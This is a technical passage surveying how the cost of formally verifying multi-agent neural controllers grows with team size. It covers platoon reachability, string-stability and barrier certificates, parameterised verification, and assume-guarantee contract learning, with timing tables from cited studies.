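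These success rates are estimates from 300 trial runs per subtask, with entry states chosen at random. The theorem needs a bound that holds for the worst entry state, and an average over random states can hide a low success rate there. For long missions, 300 trials are also too few. Even if none fail, they show only that a subtask's average failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence, while the 50-subtask mission needs 0.1%. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, though the predicted success rates in the maze closely matched those they measured for the whole mission.

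### From one agent to several

All these experiments involve a single agent. The arguments behind them also hold for a team if the state includes every agent, but the sets become much harder to handle. The braking study used a grid of 10,000 cells to cover one car's distance and speed. Two cars would need 100⁴, or 100 million, cells at the same resolution. Cai and colleagues warn that verification time could grow exponentially once a system has more than two state variables.

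The bridge between controller and environment extends to a team, with one bridge for each agent. These bridges would serve as the rules Uᵢ(s) in the earlier condition for team safety, and Zhou and Tripakis's method might be a way to compute them. Zhou and Tripakis didn't test it on teams, where cutting boxes would take far more computation. Halving a box along each dimension gives four pieces for one object in a plane, but 256 for four robots. If the networks are recurrent, the set I also has to cover their hidden states.

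Subtasks are harder to extend to several agents because the agents rarely finish at the same time. When one racing car enters a turn, a second could be anywhere on its own segment. The entry region would have to include the second car's position and speed, and with five kinds of segment there are 25 combinations for two cars. The problem is simpler if the agents wait for each other after each subtask. The team then has one exit region per stage, and the product bound applies to the team's probability of completing each stage. Klukas and Neary make a stronger assumption, that all agents not working on the current event stay idle, but then the agents can't save time by working in parallel.

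## How cost grows with the number of agents

Each agent added to a team brings another network to verify. The added difficulty depends mainly on how many other agents each one affects. When every agent reacts to all the others, the joint problem soon becomes too large to solve. When each agent reacts to only a few neighbours, the work can grow in proportion to the size of the team, and when all the agents are identical, it may not grow at all.

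### Everyone reacts to everyone

If each robot's state is a position in the plane, a joint query for n robots has 2n state variables and n networks, so its length grows in proportion to n. But a method that covers the joint state space with a grid needs a number of cells that grows exponentially with n. If it divides each variable's range into ten intervals, it needs 10²ⁿ cells.

| Robots | State variables | Pairs of robots | Grid cells |
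|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 20 | 45 | 10²⁰ |
| 50 | 100 | 1,225 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

MILP solvers don't need a grid, but they may have to branch on the ReLU units in every agent's network. Published joint checks of neural agents therefore cover small teams. Akintunde and colleagues verified two aircraft, and Hosseini and colleagues verified four recurrent agents. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, a check of six agents took 18 seconds for three time steps but ran for more than an hour for four, although each agent's network had only eight ReLU units.

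### One platoon, analysed both ways

*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) analyzes the same platoon both jointly and agent by agent. A platoon is a line of vehicles in which each tries to keep a fixed distance from the one ahead. A vehicle's state consists of its speed, its acceleration and the error in its distance to the vehicle ahead. Each vehicle's network takes as input only the states of that vehicle and the one ahead, and has two hidden layers of 15 ReLU units.

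The separate analysis passes a box of possible states for each vehicle from one step to the next. It computes the bounds of each box with semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems with constraints on whole matrices. Each program contains one vehicle's network, that vehicle's box and the box of the vehicle ahead. The joint analysis puts all the vehicles and networks into the same program. The table gives the times in seconds.

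| Vehicles | Joint analysis | Separate analysis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 75.39 | 7.04 | 11 |
| 3 | 562.94 | 11.60 | 49 |
| 4 | 3,636.62 | 14.17 | 257 |
| 5 | 41,025.05 | 20.82 | 1,970 |

Adding a fifth vehicle increased the time to verify the vehicles jointly from one hour to more than 11, and the time to verify them separately from 14 seconds to 21. Each added vehicle enlarges the matrices, and semidefinite solvers slow down sharply as matrices grow. The growth doesn't come from on/off patterns, because this method never branches on ReLU units.

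Gates and colleagues report that the joint and agent-by-agent analyses gave the same bounds. This makes sense if both store only boxes between steps. A vehicle's next state depends on its own current state and that of the vehicle ahead, and a box doesn't capture how two vehicles' states are related, so including the rest of the platoon can't tighten the bounds.

As with a single agent, unrolling several steps could give tighter bounds. For example, if a follower always copies the speed of the vehicle ahead, the gap between them never changes. But bounding the two speeds in separate boxes drops the fact that they are equal, so the computed bounds allow the gap to shrink at every step.

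The researchers also ran the separate analysis on nine vehicles for five steps of 0.1 seconds, or half a second of driving. Another test used a power network with four areas, where the two middle areas each have two neighbours. Their method assumes linear dynamics, but the coefficients can be uncertain within known limits.

The size of each agent's separate problem depends on how many neighbours the agent has. In this design, an agent has one small network for each neighbour and adds up the networks' outputs. In a platoon, each vehicle has one network, however long the line is. In a team of ten where every agent reacts to all the others, each agent's problem would contain nine networks.

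### Checking every pair

In a platoon, each vehicle's state includes its distance to the vehicle ahead, so a box for one vehicle is enough to rule out a collision between the two. A robot in open space may collide with any other robot, so Dong and colleagues' pairwise method needs n(n − 1)/2 checks for n robots.

The runtime test used teams of up to ten agents whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 units. Checking the single pair in a team of two took 202 seconds, while the 45 pairs in a team of ten took an average of 322 seconds each. Checking all 45 would take about four hours one after another, or between five and six minutes in parallel. The agents weren't trained to avoid each other, so the test doesn't show that ten agents were safe.

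Each query includes two controllers and lets the remaining agents be anywhere in the permitted region. This is sound, but it can cause false alarms when a controller reacts to agents outside the pair. For example, a robot might swerve into its partner only if a third robot stood in a particular place. The pairwise check would report a possible collision even if the third robot's controller never took it there.

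### A condition on each agent and its neighbours

For teams with few connections, a certificate can replace step-by-step analysis. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses certificates to prove string stability, meaning that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one agent to the next. Without string stability, if every car in a line slows by 5% more than the car ahead, a slowdown of 1 metre per second at the front becomes almost 11 metres per second at the fiftieth car.

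Each agent i has a function Vᵢ that measures how far the agent is from its desired state, with 0 meaning no deviation. A neural network represents each of these functions. The local condition is

Vᵢ(next step) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ · Vⱼ(now) + ψ · |dᵢ|

The sum covers agent i and the neighbours that influence it. The weights γᵢⱼ limit how much of each deviation carries over. The outside disturbance is dᵢ, and ψ limits its effect. For every agent, the weights must add up to at most 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

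These conditions imply a bound for the whole team. Let M(k) be the largest value of V in the team at step k, and let D be the largest disturbance. No Vⱼ exceeds M(k), so the weighted sum for any agent is at most (1 − ε) · M(k). Therefore

M(k+1) ≤ (1 − ε) · M(k) + ψD

and repeating this step gives

M(k) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ · M(0) + ψD/ε

For example, let ε = 0.1, ψ = 1, D = 0.2 and M(0) = 10. After 20 steps no agent's V can exceed about 3.2, and the bound eventually falls to 2. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for five vehicles or 5,000. As in the circular assume-guarantee rule, each agent relies on its neighbours only at the previous step.

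Sparse teams meet the condition more easily because each agent's weights must sum to less than 1. A vehicle that reacts only to the one ahead has two weights in that sum, whereas an agent with ten neighbours has eleven. A densely connected team may therefore fail the check even if it is stable.

String stability also doesn't guarantee safety, because bounding the deviations rules out a collision only if the bound is smaller than the gap between vehicles, and the local conditions don't ensure that.

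### Finding and checking the certificates

Zhou and colleagues train the functions Vᵢ and the weights together, and can include the controllers in the same training. A neural network verifier then searches for states that violate a local condition. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and trains again. In the examples they show, this took two rounds for a platoon, three for a drone formation and six for a microgrid (a small local power network).

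The researchers assume the exact equations of motion are unknown, so they train another network to predict each agent's next state. To account for its errors, they measure the largest error on a grid of test points, add an allowance for possibly larger errors between those points, and make the local condition stricter by a corresponding margin.

The grid covers only an agent, its neighbours and the disturbance. If each vehicle has two state variables and its only neighbour is the vehicle ahead, the grid has five dimensions, including one for the disturbance. With 20 values per dimension, that makes 3.2 million points. A second neighbour would add two dimensions and raise the total to 1.28 billion. The number of points still grows exponentially, but with the number of neighbours instead of the size of the team.

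The margin makes the condition impossible to meet when every agent is exactly in its desired state and there is no disturbance, because every V is then 0 and the next value would have to be negative. A practical check has to leave out a small region around this state or relax the condition there, but the published theorem has no such exception.

### Reusing a certificate

As with contracts, one query can cover several identical agents, provided they also have the same certificate, weights and kinds of neighbours. For example, a star-shaped network with identical outer agents needs only two checks, one for the central agent and one for an outer agent, and a ring of identical agents needs only one.

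An algorithm by Zhou and colleagues applies this idea to find the smallest set of agents to check. It also searches larger teams for copies of previously verified groups. Their theorem for these copies uses a one-to-one map from the new team into the verified one, so as stated it covers only teams no larger than the verified one. For larger teams, the justification is that the repeated local conditions are identical.

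Another theorem shows that when agents join a verified team, only the new agents need checking if the existing ones don't react to them, because the existing agents' conditions stay the same. This applies to a vehicle that joins the back of a platoon, but not to one that cuts into the middle, because the vehicle behind it gets a new neighbour.

Agents don't always have to be identical. Suppose human drivers differ in a few parameters, such as how strongly they react to a gap, and their next state depends linearly on those parameters. If the functions Vᵢ are convex, checking the extreme combinations of the parameters covers every combination in between. But if each parameter has a minimum and a maximum, the number of extreme combinations doubles with each added parameter, reaching 1,024 for ten parameters.

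### What the 50-vehicle test compared

The main scaling test compared full retraining and verification with the reduced method, which checks only representative agents. Each run had a four-hour limit. The table shows average times over three runs, in seconds.

| System | Agents | Full method, total | Reduced method, training | Reduced method, verification | Reduced method, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
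| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 | 1,066 | 41 | 1,108 |
| Platoon | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,072 | 47 | 1,108 |
| Drones | 6 | over 4 hours | 411 | 785 | 1,200 |
| Drones | 20 | over 4 hours | 414 | 791 | 1,210 |
| Microgrid | 10 | over 4 hours | 392 | 521 | 920 |
| Microgrid | 50 | over 4 hours | 436 | 614 | 1,051 |

The 1,108 seconds for 50 vehicles are mostly training time, and verification took 47 seconds. The average training and verification times add up to 1,119 seconds, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. The reduced method's time barely changed between 10 and 50 vehicles because it still had to check only a few representatives.

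The full method trains certificates for the whole team and checks every agent's local condition, so it is a compositional approach rather than a joint proof. The test therefore shows what Zhou and colleagues save by not repeating equivalent checks, but not how long a joint verifier would take on 50 vehicles. The four-hour limit covers both training and verification, and the results don't show which of them used up the time.

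A second test added new agents to a verified team and compared the full method with one that reused the existing controllers.

| System | Method | Training | Verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, 5 + 5 vehicles | Full | 1,632 s | 236 s | 1,868 s |
| Platoon, 5 + 5 vehicles | Reuse | 1,592 s | 61 s | 1,653 s |
| Drones, 3 + 1 | Full | 200 s | 505 s | 706 s |
| Drones, 3 + 1 | Reuse | 251 s | 108 s | 360 s |

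Reuse cut the platoon's verification time by 74%, from 236 seconds to 61, but cut total time by only 12%, because training took most of it. For the drones, reuse roughly halved total time. The times also varied a lot between runs. Fully verifying a ten-vehicle platoon took an average of 138 seconds in the first test and 236 in this one.

In simulations, the lead vehicle's speed varied by 7 metres per second in a slow wave. With the original controllers, the disturbance grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the new controllers, the factor stayed below 1, at 0.993. With an earlier compositional method, it reached 1.12.

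### Barrier certificates for many robots

Three of the same researchers extended the approach to collisions. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, note that work on neural string-stability certificates had left out safety. Their method adds a barrier function hᵢ for each agent, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Its inputs are the states of agent i and a limited number of nearby agents. The condition is

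rate of change of hᵢ ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ · hⱼ

The sum again covers agent i and its neighbours. Only the weight on agent i's own barrier may be negative.

Suppose every barrier starts above zero and agent i's barrier, hᵢ, is the first to reach zero. At that moment agent i's own term is zero and its neighbours' terms are zero or more, so hᵢ can't be falling. So no barrier can be the first to become negative, and the whole team stays safe. The argument also requires that hᵢ doesn't jump below zero when another agent comes into range.

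Because hᵢ depends on the neighbours' positions, it also changes when they move. The paper describes each verification query as containing a single agent's controller. Such a query is sound only if it also limits how the neighbours can move. Including their controllers would do this, but the query would then grow with the number of neighbours.

Local barriers work only for properties that local checks can establish. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a team as safe exactly when every agent's neighbourhood is safe, and assumes that only agents within a certain radius affect an agent's safety. This works for avoiding collisions, because two robots about to collide must be close together. It doesn't work for keeping the whole team connected by radio, because four robots could split into two distant pairs that can't communicate with each other, even though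 each robot still has a neighbour in range.

### Proofs and tests at large scale

Training a barrier function doesn't prove anything by itself, because training penalises violations only at sampled states. A verifier or a mathematical argument still has to cover the states in between.

Claims about large numbers of robots often concern training and simulation. *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that learned barrier certificates have scaled to more agents than earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues, comparing methods, list certificate learning as offering safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. Zhou, Wu and Yang point out that neural graph control barrier functions, a well-known method for large teams, lack formal verification.

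The method includes a verifier, but its main simulations use small teams. In one, a leader and three followers drive past three obstacles to a target 20 metres away, and the other is a platoon of four vehicles. The argument for larger teams is that certificates can be reused, under a theorem with the same one-to-one mapping as the string stability theorem. Much larger teams of identical robots could still share certificates, provided the verified conditions cover every neighbourhood that can occur in the larger team, including those too large to occur in a team of four.

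### Any number of identical agents

A different method covers every team size with a fixed number of checks. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell) describes it as reducing a system with any number of agents to systems with a bounded number of agents. All the agents must be copies of one template, with the same network, program for choosing actions and starting state.

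The method assumes that an agent's next state may depend on its own action and on which actions occurred in the team, but not on who performed them or how many agents did. In the guarding game described earlier, for example, one guard protects the colony as well as ten do.

Suppose the property, such as "these two agents are alive after five steps", concerns m agents. The verifier models those m agents individually and replaces all the others with a single "zero-one agent". For each state an individual agent can be in, the zero-one agent records only whether at least one of the other agents is in it.

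All agents in the guarding game start with 3 health points, so the zero-one agent starts in the state {3}. Its state after one step depends on what the agents it represents do:

- If some guard (losing 2 points) and some rest (regaining 1), it becomes {1, 4}.
- If all of them guard, it becomes {1}.
- If all of them rest and one of the m individual agents guards, it becomes {4}.
- If nobody in the colony guards, all agents lose 3 points, so it becomes {0}.

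The list is the same for ten other agents or ten million.

### How many agents the verifier has to check

A property that must hold in every run holds for every team of at least m agents exactly when two checks succeed. One check covers the m agents alone, and the other covers them together with the zero-one agent.

Every run of a larger team corresponds to a run with the zero-one agent, so the second check misses no failures. Conversely, for any fixed number of steps, a large enough team can reproduce every run with the zero-one agent, because it has enough members to fill all the recorded states. Any failure the second check finds is therefore real for some team size.

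A property such as "at least two agents can survive" needs to hold in only one run. If it holds for one team size, it also holds for every larger one, because a new agent can copy an existing one, which leaves the set of actions unchanged. Kouvaros and colleagues call such a size an emergence threshold. The verifier only has to check teams up to the size that can reproduce every run with the zero-one agent for the required number of steps. If the property fails at that size, it has no threshold.

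In the guarding game, that size was two agents for two steps and three agents for three to five steps. The table shows how many seconds it took to check whether at least two agents could survive.

| Colony size | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 (fails) | 5.49 (fails) | 61.47 (fails) |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
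| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

For five steps, the first two rows give the answer for colonies of every size. Two agents can't both survive, but in any colony of three or more, some two agents can. These two checks took 195 seconds in total, while a direct check of six agents didn't finish in an hour. The times don't include the work of establishing that three agents are enough.

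The lower rows show why the researchers wanted to avoid checking larger colonies. Kouvaros and colleagues say runtime grows exponentially with the number of agents. The two-step column roughly fits this, with runtime multiplying by about 2.7 on average for each added agent. The five-step column is less regular, since three agents took 133 seconds and four took 4, probably because the solver can stop as soon as it finds one run in which two agents survive.

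The researchers also checked whether at least two or three agents survive in every run. This property fails after one step, because every agent might rest and drop from 3 points to 0. With the zero-one agent, the one-step check took 0.7 seconds for two individual agents and 1.8 seconds for three. The five-step check took 21 and 2,197 seconds, and the three-step and six-step checks exceeded an hour for both two and three agents. Verification time still depends on how many agents the property mentions, though no longer on the size of the colony.

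### What identical agents leave out

Requiring identical agents excludes a team whose leader has its own network, a team that mixes drones and ground vehicles, and robots that start in different states. It also excludes a team in which an engineer has retrained only some members.

Because the model ignores how many agents take each action, it also excludes cases where that number matters. For example, it can't distinguish one robot pushing a box from two, even when the box is too heavy for one to move. It also can't represent traffic slowing down as more cars enter a road.

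Each network also observes only its own agent's state and the shared environment. Robots that steer around each other need to observe particular neighbours' positions, so the method doesn't directly cover the collision-avoidance policies studied by Dong and colleagues. The string-stability certificates do let an agent react to a particular neighbour's exact state, and they allow several types of agent in one team.

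Finally, the zero-one agent can require a lot of computation when an individual agent has many possible states, because each state of the zero-one agent is a set of those states. The five health levels in the guarding game allow 31 non-empty sets. A robot that could be in any of 100 grid cells would allow about 10³⁰, although a short run from a single starting state would reach far fewer.

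## What it costs to find the assumptions

A contract can replace one huge query with a few small ones, but someone has to find the contract first. If that takes longer than the joint proof would have, splitting the problem saves no time. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) applied assume-guarantee reasoning to large verification problems and found that success "depends critically on the construction of suitable abstraction modules", which are simplified stand-ins for the other components.

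Most of the evidence about this cost comes from conventional software, where researchers have automated the search for assumptions.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, describe a method for components that are finite automata and interact through shared actions such as "send". To prove a property P of two components, the method needs an assumption A such that M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A. It finds A with L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton by testing sequences of actions and proposing candidates:

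1. L* picks short sequences of shared actions. For each one, a model checker determines whether M₁ could violate P while following it. If not, the sequence is acceptable.
2. L* builds the smallest automaton that agrees with these results. This is the candidate for A.
3. The model checker tests M₁ under A. If M₁ can still violate P, the candidate permits too much, and L* uses the counterexample to build another.
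4. If M₁ passes, the model checker tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If it does, the proof is complete.
5. If M₂ breaks A, the model checker replays the offending sequence on M₁. If M₁ then violates P, the system has a real error. If it doesn't, the candidate was too strict, and L* builds one that permits the sequence.

In the paper's example, a component called Input accepts an item, sends it to a second component, Output, and waits for an acknowledgement. Output delivers the item and then sends the acknowledgement. The property to verify is that inputs and deliveries alternate, starting with an input.

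The first candidate permits sends and acknowledgements in any order but no deliveries. It would let Input send an item, receive an acknowledgement and accept another item before Output had delivered anything. L* therefore generates a second candidate, which forbids an acknowledgement directly after a send. Both components pass with this candidate, so the proof takes two. With a different Output that can receive several sends in a row, the second candidate is too strict, and the method needs four candidates.

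For finite components, the method always ends with the right answer. If the final assumption has n states, L* produces at most n − 1 wrong candidates. The number of sequences it tests grows in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of shared actions and m is the length of the longest counterexample. With eight shared actions, kn² is 800 for an assumption with 10 states and 2 million for one with 500. Each test is a separate run of the model checker. In the worst case, n grows exponentially with the size of the component.

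### Does splitting beat the joint check?

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2006) tested whether learned assumptions make the split worthwhile. For a set of systems and properties, they considered every way of dividing each system into two parts and compared the results with joint checks. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks.

The full version of the study, *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), reports that splitting could verify larger systems than the joint check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The researchers called the results discouraging.

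Trying every division takes a lot of computation, because a system with m components has 2^(m−1) − 1 divisions into two parts. Chiron, a graphical interface in the study, has modules called artists that draw on the screen. The version with two artists has eight components and 127 divisions, while the version with five has 11 components and 1,023 divisions.

Păsăreanu and colleagues give a more favourable account of part of the 2006 study, which covered nine properties of Chiron and four of a simulated petrol station. They say that for most of these properties, learning performed better than the joint check and found assumptions with a single state. Both accounts can be right, because splitting the check may save work on a small system without making it feasible to check a much larger one.

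For their own experiments, Păsăreanu and colleagues chose some of the harder properties. They also tried to make the assumptions smaller by including fewer shared actions. In a system where a server grants two clients access to a resource, the clients and server share eight actions, and L* learns an assumption with eight states. Using only the four "grant" and "cancel" actions, it learns a three-state assumption that is still enough for the proof.

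Leaving out too many actions causes false alarms. Without client 2's "cancel", for example, the server appears to grant the resource to both clients at once. The method starts with the shared actions that the property mentions and adds others when a counterexample turns out to be false.

The table shows the method's times, in seconds, when it learned a chain of assumptions, one component at a time. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory. The rover software manages users competing for shared resources on NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers.

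| System | Learning with all shared actions | Learning with fewer actions | Joint check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | over limit | 46.9 | 0.78 |
| Chiron property 1, 5 artists | over limit | 6.56 | 1.20 |
| Chiron property 2, 5 artists | over limit | over limit | 1.53 |
| Rover software, 2 users | 21.9 | 1.60 | 0.02 |
| Rover software, 4 users | over limit | 13.7 | 1.46 |
| Rover software, 5 users | over limit | 35.2 | 27.7 |
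| Rover software, 6 users | over limit | 91.8 | over limit |

Across all sizes, the joint check was faster in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was the largest rover system, where it exceeded the limit after 600 seconds. The joint check's time had grown 19-fold between four and five users, while the time for learning with fewer actions had grown less than threefold. Splitting can therefore become faster as systems grow, but most of these systems were too small for that.

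The times also exclude the search for an order of the components. The researchers did this search in advance by generating every possible order and picking the one with the smallest interfaces. Eleven components have about 40 million orders, and for some of the larger systems they had to reuse an order from a smaller version.

### Better ways to divide software

Later work has tried to reduce the effort of finding the assumptions and choosing the parts. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou start with a simplified version of a component and add detail when a proof fails. Unlike L*, this method doesn't require the assumption to be a deterministic automaton, which can be much larger than an equivalent nondeterministic one. In *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Zhu, He and colleagues call finding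 a good way to divide the system a "vexing problem" and use data mining to choose one.

*Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) describes a tool that breaks a system into small components, then regroups some of them before verification, because checking the smallest pieces separately can take more work than checking the whole system. There are 115,975 ways to group ten components, so the tool uses rules of thumb to select a few groupings and tries them in parallel.

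The method combines the parts one by one instead of learning assumptions. It reduces each intermediate result to a smaller equivalent automaton and stops early if the parts combined so far are enough for the proof.

The main example is a protocol in which several database managers must agree whether to commit a transaction. With ten managers, a standard joint model checker examined more than 48 million states in an hour without finishing. Checking four components took 92 seconds and at most 261,002 states, even without regrouping. Across a wider set of protocols, Dardik and colleagues describe their tool's performance only as competitive with the joint checker's.

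*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) combines the two kinds of proof by developing a theory of contracts that lets each component have its own inductive invariant.

### Refining assumptions inside a neural network

L* can't be applied directly to most neural controllers, because it needs a finite list of actions. An engineer could create one by dividing a robot's position into a 100 × 100 grid and treating each cell as an action, but k would then be 10,000. Even for an assumption with ten states, kn² would be 1 million, and each test would require a neural network verifier.

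CoVeNN, the layer-splitting tool from *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, uses a simpler kind of assumption. Between two parts of the network, it is a box with a lower and upper limit for each neuron's output. The tool finds these limits as follows:

1. Compute rough but valid limits for the output of each part.
2. Check whether the last part satisfies the property for every input within its limits. If so, the proof is complete.
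3. Otherwise, search for the smallest and largest outputs that each earlier part actually produces. The true range is at least this wide.
4. Choose tighter candidate limits somewhere between the observed range and the rough limits, for the neurons whose ranges are widest.
5. Have an existing verifier try to prove the candidates. If it can't prove one, loosen that limit by the amount the verifier reports.
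6. Check the last part again, and repeat from step 3 if necessary, for up to four rounds.

In the paper's example, the first part of a small network has two outputs. The rough limits are ±5 and ±10, while the observed values reach only ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN tries ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove these, but it can prove ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to verify the second part. A failed guess still yields a valid assumption, whereas a wrong candidate in L* only provides information for the next one.

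The researchers evaluated CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. Some of the networks classify images and others reconstruct them. CoVeNN needs an underlying verifier, and the researchers tested it with two leading ones, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN.

| Method | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |
| CoVeNN with αβ-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, no refinement | 45 |
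| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| αβ-CROWN alone | 11 |

Splitting the network without refining the assumptions gave about a threefold improvement over NeuralSAT alone, and refinement roughly doubled that, bringing the total to nearly sevenfold. Tightening up to 64 neurons at a time led to 83 proofs, and 128 led to 95, but 256 led to only 91 or 92 because more runs reached the one-hour time limit.

### Why memory was the bottleneck

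The leading verifiers run on GPUs, and the GPU in these tests had 24 GB of memory. A verifier that needs more stops without an answer. Duong and colleagues point out that networks are growing faster than GPU memory. Moving the work to a CPU didn't help, because the runs either crashed or took more than 30 minutes for a single pass.

CoVeNN needs less memory because it verifies one part at a time. In a separate test on image classifiers built from repeated blocks of layers, both standard verifiers worked on networks with up to nine blocks but ran out of memory at 12. CoVeNN could verify properties of a network with 36 blocks and about a million neurons by splitting it into three parts.

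When the whole network fitted in memory, CoVeNN had no such advantage. It proved exactly as many properties as NeuralSAT on networks with three, six and nine blocks. The researchers deliberately chose benchmarks that existing tools could not handle, so the sevenfold improvement mainly shows how much splitting helps when the whole network does not fit in memory.

### Layers and agents

CoVeNN doesn't split a team by agent, and its method for repairing a guessed assumption that fails may not work for agents that react to each other, because loosening one agent's limits can invalidate another's. Even a single agent's next position depends on its current one.

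Repairing a failed assumption by repeatedly loosening it can go on forever, as it does for the two corridor robots from the assume-guarantee example. Robot 1 moves to ½x₁ − ½x₂. Suppose the engineer guesses that x₁ stays between −2 and −1, and x₂ between 1 and 3. The lowest value x₁ can take next is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so the guess fails. Loosening the lower limit to −2.5 allows a next value of −2.75, and loosening it again allows −2.875. A limit of −3 would pass immediately, but each round only halves the remaining distance to −3, so this method never reaches it.

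### Counting the candidate contracts

An engineer could instead list possible guarantees for each agent and test combinations of them. If each of n agents has 20 possible guarantees and one is chosen for each agent, there are 20ⁿ combinations. The table also shows how long it would take to test them all at one per second.

| Agents | Candidate contracts | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 7 minutes |
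| 3 | 8,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 37 days |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | about 325,000 years |

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which certifies circular contracts for shields, limits this search to keep it manageable. Formulas have a maximum depth of two, where a basic statement such as "the gap is safe" has depth one. The search tests "always" formulas before formulas about the next step and stops after a fixed number of combinations.

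| Environment | Agents | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 2 | 12,001 | 22 |
| Routing | 2 | 4,097 | 81 |
| Trains | 2 | 4,097 | 337 |
| Foraging | 2 | 4,097 | 390 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the first four environments, the search reached its limit with only two learning agents. The warehouse total equals 37², the number of combinations that two agents with 37 options each would have. Five such agents would have about 69 million.

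The depth limit excludes contracts that coordinate actions over several steps. For example, "Whenever robot 1 signals, robot 2 waits at the next step" exceeds the limit because it needs a next-step formula inside an "always" formula. Because the number of combinations is also capped, a failed search doesn't prove that no contract exists. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can preserve the best safe team behaviour, but only if the library contains a contract that permits it.

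Choosing guarantees in a fixed order takes far fewer tests. With five agents, the engineer can test up to 20 formulas for agent 1, keep one that works, and then do the same for each remaining agent, for a total of at most 100 tests. The fixed order rules out contracts in which agents rely on each other, and an early choice may leave a later agent with no formula that works.

For finished controllers, an engineer can also search circular contracts without testing every combination. The engineer puts all 100 formulas into one contract and removes any that are false in some starting state. Each agent's check may then assume that all the remaining formulas held at the previous step. The engineer removes every formula that fails and repeats the checks until all the rest pass. Each unsuccessful round removes at least one formula, so this takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 checks.

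With an exact verifier, the final list includes every formula that appears in any working contract built from the original list. If the final list doesn't imply team safety, no other selection from the original list will. The method relies on the networks being fixed, so that adding a true assumption can only make a check easier to pass. In shielding, by contrast, an added obligation also changes what the agents may do. The method also can't find a guarantee that isn't on the original list.

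Training agents to meet a chosen contract, as Klukas and Neary do, removes the need to find one that fits existing networks. But the contract may rule out better behaviour or be impossible for any policy to meet, and either problem may become clear only after extensive training.

### When the search fails

Some safe teams have no simple contract. Suppose exactly one of two robots enters a doorway at each of 1,000 steps, and both networks have learned the schedule, which has no pattern. A contract made of separate guarantees for each robot must be as long as the schedule, because it has to specify whose turn it is at every step. Any looser pair of guarantees would allow both robots to enter at once.

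A contract can also be true but too weak to prove the property, like the constant limits on the approaching robots' moves. Replaying the resulting counterexample with the real networks shows that it is a false alarm, but not which relation the contract is missing. If the engineer tightens the contract in the wrong place, it may become false for the agent that has to satisfy it.

Adding detail can eventually make the assumption as complex as the agent it describes. In the rover system with three users, the learned assumption had reached 501 states when the run hit its limit, although the joint check took only 0.11 seconds. A ReLU network with 16 units can have up to 65,536 on/off patterns, each with its own linear formula. If the contract has to reproduce all of those formulas, the check on one agent includes the other agent's entire behaviour, which makes it a joint check.
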